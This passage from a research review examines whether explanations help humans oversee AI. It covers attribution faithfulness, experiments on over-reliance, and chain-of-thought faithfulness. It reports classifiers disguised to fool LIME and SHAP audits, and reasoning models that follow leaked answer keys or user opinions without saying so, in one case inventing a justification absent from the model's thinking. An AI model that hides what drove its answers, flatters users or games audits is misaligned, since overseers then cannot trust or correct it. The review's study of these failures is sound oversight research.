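More demanding tests compare the scores with the effects of direct interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. SHAP scores moderately predicted which features would have large effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the experiment, but did not significantly predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. This is a serious gap, since 19 of the 25 data scientists in Krishna's interviews considered direction critical.

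*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated family of interventions, and if the model's training has prepared it for those interventions. For example, training on many texts with missing words prepares a model for inputs with words removed. This would deal with the problem of unnatural inputs, but only developers could meet the training condition, so the definition offers little to an overseer whose employer has bought a finished system.

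### Harmless-looking attributions for a biased classifier

All of these tests are less reassuring when the developer wants to hide how a model makes decisions. Slack and colleagues used data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants to build classifiers that decided purely by race or gender. They then disguised the classifiers so that LIME and SHAP would give harmless-looking attributions. LIME ranked an innocuous feature as most important, instead of race or gender, in 91% to 100% of test cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first in 67% to 100% of cases.

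The disguised classifiers still discriminated. Those built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased ones in every test case, and those built to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases. An auditor who relied on the attributions would have missed the discrimination, but one who compared the decisions for each group in the real records would have found it quickly. The experiment shows that someone with a motive to pass an attribution test can game it, but not how often companies do this.

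### Can people predict the classifier?

Even a faithful attribution helps only if people learn from it. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports experiments with 1,150 online participants who tried to predict a classifier's answers. They studied three batches of five images shown with the classifier's answers, and after each batch they predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier.

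There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average accuracy without explanations and each group's accuracy relative to that average, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

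| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without maps | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised participants' average accuracy on the huskies from 62% to 82%. A heat map that highlights the snow makes the classifier's mistake obvious. With the foxes, none of the six methods Fel tested beat having no explanation. Fel suggests this is because a heat map shows which regions affected the classifier's output but not which properties of those regions did. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, the participant still doesn't know what about the ears mattered. The methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports Fel's proposal.

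The uninformative maps made people worse at two of the three tasks. In the last fox test, participants who had studied them were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for those who had seen no maps. Fel's conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Each group had only about 30 people, the differences between groups in the fox task were not statistically significant overall, and the uninformative maps did not make people worse at the leaf task.

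Fel also compared usefulness with deletion scores. Methods with better deletion scores did not tend to produce more useful maps, and in the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Six methods per task are too few to establish that pursuing faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but the results do mean that a good deletion score is no evidence that a person will understand the classifier better.

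### What an overseer can do with an attribution

An attribution is most useful for suggesting what to test. If the heat map for a photo of a wolf highlights the snow, the overseer can test whether the classifier mislabels photos of huskies in snow. This works even if the attribution method is mediocre, because she checks the suspicion against the classifier's behaviour. To interpret an attribution score, she needs to know which method produced it and what that method compared the input with.

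The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. A list of factors that leaves out race does not show that the model does not use race, and a map centred on the animal does not show that the model has recognised the animal's right features. An attribution also does not show whether the output is correct. If the applicant's two missed payments were a clerical error, SHAP would still give them 4.5, and the explanation would be faithful even though the decision was wrong.

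None of these studies measured whether attributions prevent harm. Fel's participants came closest to doing an overseer's work, but they only predicted what a classifier would do and never had to decide whether to stop it.

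## Whether explanations help people catch AI mistakes

In a more direct test of explainability, people make the decisions themselves with advice from an AI system, and only some of them also see explanations for the advice. Researchers then count how many of the system's mistakes each group corrects. If explainability tracks oversight quality, the group with explanations should correct more mistakes without rejecting more of the good advice.

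### How the experiments work

Researchers testing whether explanations help people catch AI mistakes need cases with known answers and an AI system that is wrong fairly often. In a one-step design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together. In a two-step design, they answer on their own, then see the advice and give a final answer. The two-step design reveals more because it shows whether participants who agree with the system changed their answer to match it or had already reached the same answer.

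The informative cases are those in which the participant's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Switching to wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A useful explanation reduces one of these without increasing the other by as much. An explanation that only makes people more compliant reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. In signal detection terms, it shifts their threshold for accepting advice without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

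However, the two-step design makes people form an opinion before they see the advice, which may change how they treat it. An overseer with a queue of finished outputs usually doesn't form an opinion first.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in total. They estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula, with the amount it added for each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose almost all the apartments so that both versions predicted the same price, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

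In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then judged twelve more. A fifth of them had no model. The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it gave a very high price to a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, which made this model the most understandable by the usual standards of interpretability research. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model made its largest mistake, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people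 who couldn't.

The researchers invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The claim that the model was wrong rests on the judgement that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home. That judgement seems safe, and people without a model did give lower estimates. The two-bathroom apartment was real. For that apartment, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's, but a later, unplanned analysis found larger pricing errors among people who saw the formula.

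A second experiment with 750 people divided the prices by ten, to match typical US homes, and the results were much the same. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that people who made their own estimate first were more likely to notice the strange layout.

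The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the warning, the formula again made them worse at correcting the model. Those who saw the warning made larger corrections, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

A one-line warning was therefore more useful than full access to the model. The warning is closer to NIST's fourth principle, knowledge limits, than to an explanation of how the model works. But the experimenters knew which apartments were odd. A real system would have to detect unusual cases itself, and it would miss some and flag some ordinary ones by mistake.

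### Explanations that raised acceptance of wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations could help people and an AI system do better together than either could alone. They used three datasets and a system about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

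It matters that the system was no better than the participants. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the system's answer in an extra fraction *q* of the cases where they disagree with it, regardless of who is right. Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *H* the accuracy of people alone. The cases that only the system gets right exceed those that only the person gets right by *A* − *H*, so accuracy changes by

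*q* × (*A* − *H*).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that provides realistic values. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. If *q* were 0.2, accuracy would rise by 3.6 percentage points. For classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people alone were right 81%, so the same indiscriminate trust would lower accuracy by 1.6 points. If people and the AI were equally accurate, as in Bansal's experiments, this trust would not change accuracy on average.

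A rise in accuracy isn't enough to show that explanations help people oversee AI. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best human-AI team. Those improvements could have come entirely from people deferring to the more accurate AI, and an organisation could improve accuracy further by removing the overseer.

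A more recent study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), separates the two kinds of acceptance. It used a two-step design in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The analysis covered 283 participants, who each judged 15 students with advice that was right in 11 cases. One group saw no explanations. The others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights on the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

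Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own. After seeing the system's advice, they were right 72.3% of the time, about as often as the system itself. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
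| Text explanations, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanations, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

A perfect overseer would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Text explanations made people without AI experience very willing to switch, but almost equally so in both columns. People with AI experience told the two columns' cases apart better, but no better than participants as a whole. Spillner and colleagues did not run statistical tests on these subgroups, and the text condition had only 74 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

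The format of the explanation seemed to matter more than the content. Text, bar charts and highlights all conveyed the same kind of information, but compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with bar charts, while highlights had no significant effect. These figures have wide margins of error (roughly 2 to 22 for text). The comparison is also imperfect because the text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round with a trained model, whereas in the earlier round the researchers had chosen the system's answers by hand and worked out the explanations afterwards.

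### Explanations that made checking cheaper

People can't use an explanation to catch a mistake if they don't read it. In the later round of their study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

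The researchers first took this to mean that nearly everyone was clicking at random, but people who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. The researchers later thought they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where every participant already agreed with the system. Throughout the experiment, people spent only about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them. They seem to have used explanations mainly to settle disagreements, which is reasonable when time is limited but doesn't protect against mistakes that the overseer and the system share.

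Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats this behaviour as a choice based on costs and benefits. The idea can be put in a simple inequality. If *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is what the person loses by accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

assuming that a check always finds the mistake. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time and a wrong answer costs her €2. Checking is then worth 20 cents to her. If it takes effort that she values at 30 cents, she will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 10 cents makes checking worthwhile. So does a bonus that raises *L* to €4, even without an explanation.

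The experiments fit this account. When Vasconcelos made the task harder, people used the explanations and over-relied on the AI less than when they saw only its prediction. On an easy task, checking already takes little effort, so an explanation can't save much. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-reliance rose. Over-reliance fell when people could earn more for correct work. In a further test, participants gave up money to get an AI whose explanations were easier to understand, or to have an AI's help on a harder task.

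The inequality also accounts for explanations that do harm. If a fluent explanation convinces the reader that the advice is wrong only 2% of the time, checking seems to be worth 4 cents, and she may stop checking even when it costs 10 cents. An explanation can lower both the cost of checking and the apparent need for it, so its net effect depends on which falls more.

An explanation is therefore useful if a person can check it against something else. If an AI system reports that a contract allows termination after 30 days, a page reference lets a lawyer find the clause in seconds. A paragraph on why such clauses are common may be easier to read, but it doesn't help her find out whether this contract has one. Even the page reference wouldn't reveal an amendment at the back that cancels the clause, so a quick check catches only some mistakes. A survey that asks whether explanations are clear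 doesn't measure whether they help people catch mistakes.

### What an explanation adds to what a person knows

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it can improve a specific decision. The researcher lists the possible actions and states of the world, assigns a score to each combination, and estimates from past cases how the available information relates to the true state. She then calculates the average score of someone who makes the best possible use of that information, which is an upper limit to compare with the scores of real people.

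The method produces three main quantities:

- The *theoretic value* is the ideal decision-maker's gain from seeing the full details of each case compared with knowing only the overall frequencies. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of the possible gain that people's own decisions don't already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the change in people's average score when they actually receive the explanation.

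In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5. Suppose there are 100 patients whose X-rays may show a shadow, a blurred edge, both or neither.

| X-ray | Patients | With the disease | Best choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and blurred edge | 25 | 20 | Biopsy | 0.8 |
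| Shadow only | 25 | 15 | Biopsy | 0.6 |
| Blurred edge only | 25 | 15 | Biopsy | 0.6 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | No biopsy | 0.5 |

Half the patients have the disease, so the best possible average without the X-rays is 0.5. With perfect use of the X-rays it is 0.625. The theoretic value is the difference, 0.125.

Now suppose the doctor always notices the shadow but overlooks the blurred edge. She performs biopsies on the 50 patients with a shadow, 35 of whom have the disease. She averages 0.7 on those 50 patients and 0.5 on the rest, so her overall average is 0.6, which leaves only 0.025 to gain.

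One heat map marks the shadow and another marks the blurred edge. Either map would let someone who saw nothing else raise the score from 0.5 to 0.6. For this doctor, the first adds nothing and the second can add up to 0.025. If her average with the second map is 0.61, its behavioural value is 0.01, or 40% of the possible gain.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the case details and the prediction, because a program computes the explanation from those two things and so adds no information. Explanations can help only because people don't make full use of the information they have. It is therefore important to find out what people overlook before choosing an explanation, and a faithfulness score doesn't measure that.

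In a test on real hospital records, the theoretic value for the biopsy decision was about 0.12. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation added little to the doctors' own decisions, which the researchers had inferred from radiology reports. Almost all of the possible gain depended on using more of the information in the original data.

They then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, from Bansal's study, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to people without explanations.

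| Task | Explanation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heat map of words | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive reviews | Similar examples | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive reviews | Random heat map | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four types | between 0 and 1 |
| Beer reviews | Four types | between −2 and 0 |

On deceptive reviews, people's own decisions had captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so explanations had plenty of room to help. On sentiment, most explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. According to Guo and colleagues, the original researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot without explanations.

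Heat maps that highlighted random words helped almost as much as real ones, and the intervals overlap, which makes it hard to attribute the real maps' benefit to better understanding. Coloured words may have made people read more carefully, or any sign of analysis may have made them trust a system that was more accurate than they were. Either would raise accuracy, but only more careful reading would make people better overseers.

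An explanation can be useful even if people can't use it to verify the AI's recommendation. Some researchers argue otherwise, but Guo and colleagues disagree because a summary of a system's accuracy can help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any single answer. The warning about odd apartments worked in much the same way. Still, helping people verify recommendations is probably an important way for explanations to be useful.

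In a third demonstration, which is closer to the oversight of AI development, a language model had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five of the most important features inside the audited model. An ideal decision-maker would have gained almost all the possible benefit from the first three features, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points with three features and four points with five. Because a language model made the decisions, the result is weak evidence of how human auditors would do.

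To apply the method to oversight, a researcher would have to penalize missed harms according to their severity. If the score is plain accuracy, an explanation that prevents a disaster counts the same as one that prevents a typo.

### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

Explanations can also describe a system's faults. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested charts showing how strongly an AI system was biased, against which ethnic group, and which features contributed to the bias. In principle, an overseer needs this information.

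Forty-eight laypeople in the United States decided whether to grant parole. Each decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations and 32 with recommendations and charts, in varying order. The researchers simulated the recommendations to be right exactly half the time and generated the charts with random numbers.

Someone who ignored such advice would agree with it 50% of the time. Participants agreed 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.305). The 95% interval, calculated from the reported figures, runs from a reduction in agreement of about 6.6 percentage points to an increase of about 2.1, so a modest benefit remains possible. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

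Daish and colleagues report that decisions nevertheless became fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 26.6 points when they decided alone, 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly, even though the charts were about ethnicity.

The number of cases may explain most of this. If a participant has no bias and is right 60% of the time for every group, luck alone produces an average gap of about 27 points with four Black and four white candidates, about 19 with eight of each, and about 14 with sixteen of each. The reported gaps follow almost the same pattern. The researchers ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the evidence that the charts made anyone fairer still seems weak. Repeating the experiment with the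 same number of cases in each condition would settle whether they did.

The charts also made the tool harder to use. Its average score on a standard usability questionnaire fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

### The average over 106 experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23. Neither showing the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

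The result did depend on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In the bird experiment, where people were better, the combination reached 90% accuracy, compared with 81% for people and 73% for the AI. With the fake hotel reviews, it reached 69%, below the AI's 73%.

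Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule an AI system. If so, an organisation might learn more about its oversight from how well its overseers do the task unaided than from how good the system's explanations are.

The result on explanations is weaker evidence than the number of experiments suggests, because the experiments that used explanations also differed from those that didn't in tasks, systems and participants. The analysis also combines explanations that make checking easier with explanations that only reassure people, so opposite effects could cancel out. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. The average effect gives no reason to assume that adding an explanation improves decisions, but it doesn't contradict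 the finding that some explanations reduce over-reliance under certain conditions.

### Lay participants and professional overseers

The participants in the apartment, student and parole experiments were laypeople recruited online. The parole experiment took about an hour on average, and no one in any of the three suffered from a wrong answer. All of these studies measured decisions rather than harm prevented.

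Professionals differ in ways that could help or hurt. They usually know the subject better, which the meta-analysis suggests is an advantage. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but that comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for explanations. Experience also doesn't always bring skill. Reviewing earlier research, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that police officers and other experts are not significantly better than laypeople at detecting lies.

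Incentives differ too. Participants in the apartment experiments received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so careful checking earned them nothing extra. A doctor could lose her licence over a serious mistake, which should make her check more, but a hospital that rewards speed encourages her to check less.

Errors were also far more common than in most real work, where their rarity makes people less vigilant. The advice was wrong in 27% of the student cases and half of the parole cases. Fifteen decisions are too few to show whether an overseer stops reading explanations after months of seeing the same format, or learns which ones to distrust. The apartment participants practised with the true prices, while many overseers never find out whether the output they approved was right.

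Overseers can also trust an AI system too little. Loconte and colleagues gave 373 people an AI system's judgements on whether written statements were true. They varied the system's stated accuracy and confidence but did not test explanations. People followed an accurate system more than an inaccurate one, but they departed further from its judgements as its confidence rose, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Their involvement either worsened the system's performance or had no effect. The researchers attribute this partly to people overestimating their ability to spot lies and partly to the social penalty for calling someone a liar. A fraud investigator, whose job is to make such accusations, might well respond differently.

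## Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, because an overseer can follow it without knowing about gradients or Shapley values, and it is also easy to believe. To test whether it is faithful, researchers change something that affects the answer, as one could change the postcode in a loan application, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

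### The hint test

The most common version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

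*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) includes a question about what share of Americans in 2019 considered it very important to have media free of government censorship. Suppose a model picks another option when given only the question, but switches to B when the prompt adds that, according to someone with unauthorised access to the answer key, the correct answer is B, 60%. In its reasoning on this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 referred to the leaked key and concluded that it should use the information, so the case would count as an acknowledgement. If it had cited only half-remembered surveys, the case would count as unfaithful.

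Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure endorsed an answer. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their explanations did not mention the bias.

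In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which receive extra training in producing long chains of thought. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

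### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a hint and with each of six hints. One hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list. The other five added text to the prompt and changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%).

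The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size didn't explain much of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Any of these would make it hard to compare rates between studies.

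The definition matters a great deal even within this study. Young's second method first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three language models then judged the remaining cases.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
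| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by Claude's judgements and the highest by the phrase search. Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, while the phrase search only checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time but often did not present the professor's opinion as their reason. Young suggests that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking, but this pattern appears only in Claude's judgements.

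The two methods rank some models differently, although Young also states that the ranking is stable across them. Qwen3.5-27B goes from seventh to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, while Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in both. Young checked the methods against each other but not against human labels, so there is no strong reason to prefer either ranking.

Some of the unacknowledged switches may also be accidental. When Young only moved the target answer to the top of the list, the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If about 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were also unrelated to the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. This estimate is rough because the new order may itself have influenced some answers, but it suggests that the lowest rate in the table is too low.

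### What the visible answer leaves out

Reasoning models produce thinking, which a product may hide, and an answer, which the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the thinking and the answer for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
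| Thinking does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Young calls the 55.4% "thinking-answer divergence". By the paper's definition, a model followed the hint if its answer matched the hint and not the correct answer. This doesn't require the model to switch answers, so it could include questions where the model would have given the same wrong answer without the hint. However, the number of cases for each hint is within 25 of the number in *Lie to Me*, which did require a switch, so the two sets of cases are probably almost the same.

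A bigger problem is that many visible answers were a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly to A in its thinking, noted that the answer key gave C and settled on C. Its visible answer was just "C". Young found this pattern dominant in the models with high divergence, such as Step-3.5-Flash (94.7%) and GPT-OSS-120B (93.0%). The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a single letter is a reasonable response, but it leaves no room to mention a hint. The search terms also included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of thinking but not in one letter. The 55.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models conceal something, although it shows how little an overseer can learn from answers alone.

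A few of the longer answers are more worrying. One came from DeepSeek-R1, which had one of the lowest overall divergence rates, at 23.7%. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, its thinking supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. The visible answer justified D with a mechanism involving diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking. An invented argument like this is more likely to mislead an overseer than an answer that gives only a letter, but it weighs no more heavily in a count of omissions.

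### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the reasoning

An older group of tests alters the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone has broken its argument, the argument probably didn't produce the answer. According to Young, the team found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially by task.

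These tests can't detect when reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument, and the bad argument then leads it to the hinted answer, breaking the argument will change the answer. The reasoning passes the test even though it never mentions the hint.

Later work separates the questions that the older tests ran together. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three properties of faithful reasoning. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, they are:

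- Sufficiency: the reasoning is enough to predict the answer. Formally, the remaining uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Cutting the reasoning short tests necessity. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates completeness.

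Jia and colleagues developed measures of these properties that don't need a planted hint, and checked them on two models. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, other language models judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. One measure of necessity blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, which is more precise than deleting the reasoning, and recorded how much the answer's probabilities shifted. It ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures based on gradients, which compare the answer's sensitivity to the prompt with its sensitivity to the reasoning, ranked them correctly. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be correct half the time, and the correct order was itself determined by a hint test.

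### Predicting answers to altered questions

A more practical test, which researchers call counterfactual simulation, is whether reading the reasoning helps someone predict what the model would do in a different situation. If a model recommends rejecting a loan and cites the applicant's debts in its reasoning, a reader would expect a different recommendation for an applicant without debts. If the model rejects that applicant too, the reasoning has misled the reader. The test resembles Fel's experiments, in which people tried to predict a classifier's answers, except that the explanation is text.

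In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly treat faithful reasoning as consistency between a model's description of itself and its behaviour on other inputs. They point out that a response that flatters the user can look coherent on its own. The flattery becomes visible only when someone compares the response with one given to a user who holds a different opinion.

Hase and Potts (2026) turned this test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A second language model, the simulator, sees a question along with the reasoning and answer of the model being trained, and predicts how that model will answer an altered question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the model being trained rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes reasoning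 that led to correct predictions more likely and misleading reasoning less likely. As a control, the simulator also makes predictions without the reasoning, since the answer alone may be enough to predict correctly.

In the main experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question left it out. The simulator thus had to work out whether the cue had changed the answer. Hase and Potts scored it by

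√(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears).

The cues used in training changed about 35% of the answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave to MMLU questions. A simulator that always predicted no influence would do well on plain accuracy, as would an overseer who stops nothing, but it would score zero on this measure.

Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On the one where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues that had not appeared in training. Simply telling a model to give faithful reasoning was much less effective.

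One example involved a woman who had eaten her husband's last doughnut. The user asked whether this was wrong and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model argued in its reasoning that the offence was minor, and it answered no. Hase and Potts describe this reasoning as omitting the user's opinion. The opinion does appear in the printed text, but without any statement that it decided the answer. After training, the model argued that the act was inconsiderate, then stated that it would adjust its response to the user's view. It still answered no. As Hase and Potts intended, the training made the model's deference visible without removing it. An overseer who read the reasoning would know to discount the answer, but someone who saw only the answer would be no better off.

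The training worked much less well on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The simulator's predictions became about two points more accurate. In two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning, and on MMLU there was no improvement. The training also worked less well on cues against an answer, such as a fake note marking an option as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B, the score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%.

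The models seem to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, someone or something suggesting an answer. This is useful because flattery and leaked answer keys are real problems. But a developer could use this training to score very well on hint tests while the model's reasoning remained nearly as uninformative about everything else as before. Hase and Potts trained models separately for cues and for general alterations, and found no transfer between the two.

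Only language models read the reasoning in these experiments. No one has yet tested whether the improved reasoning would help a human overseer stop more harmful outputs.

### Is chain of thought an explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is less dismissive of written reasoning than its title suggests. According to Zaman and Srivastava's reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning text is useful for communication and for monitoring undesired behaviour, but object to relying on it alone and call for additional verification and for methods that test the text against the model's internal workings.

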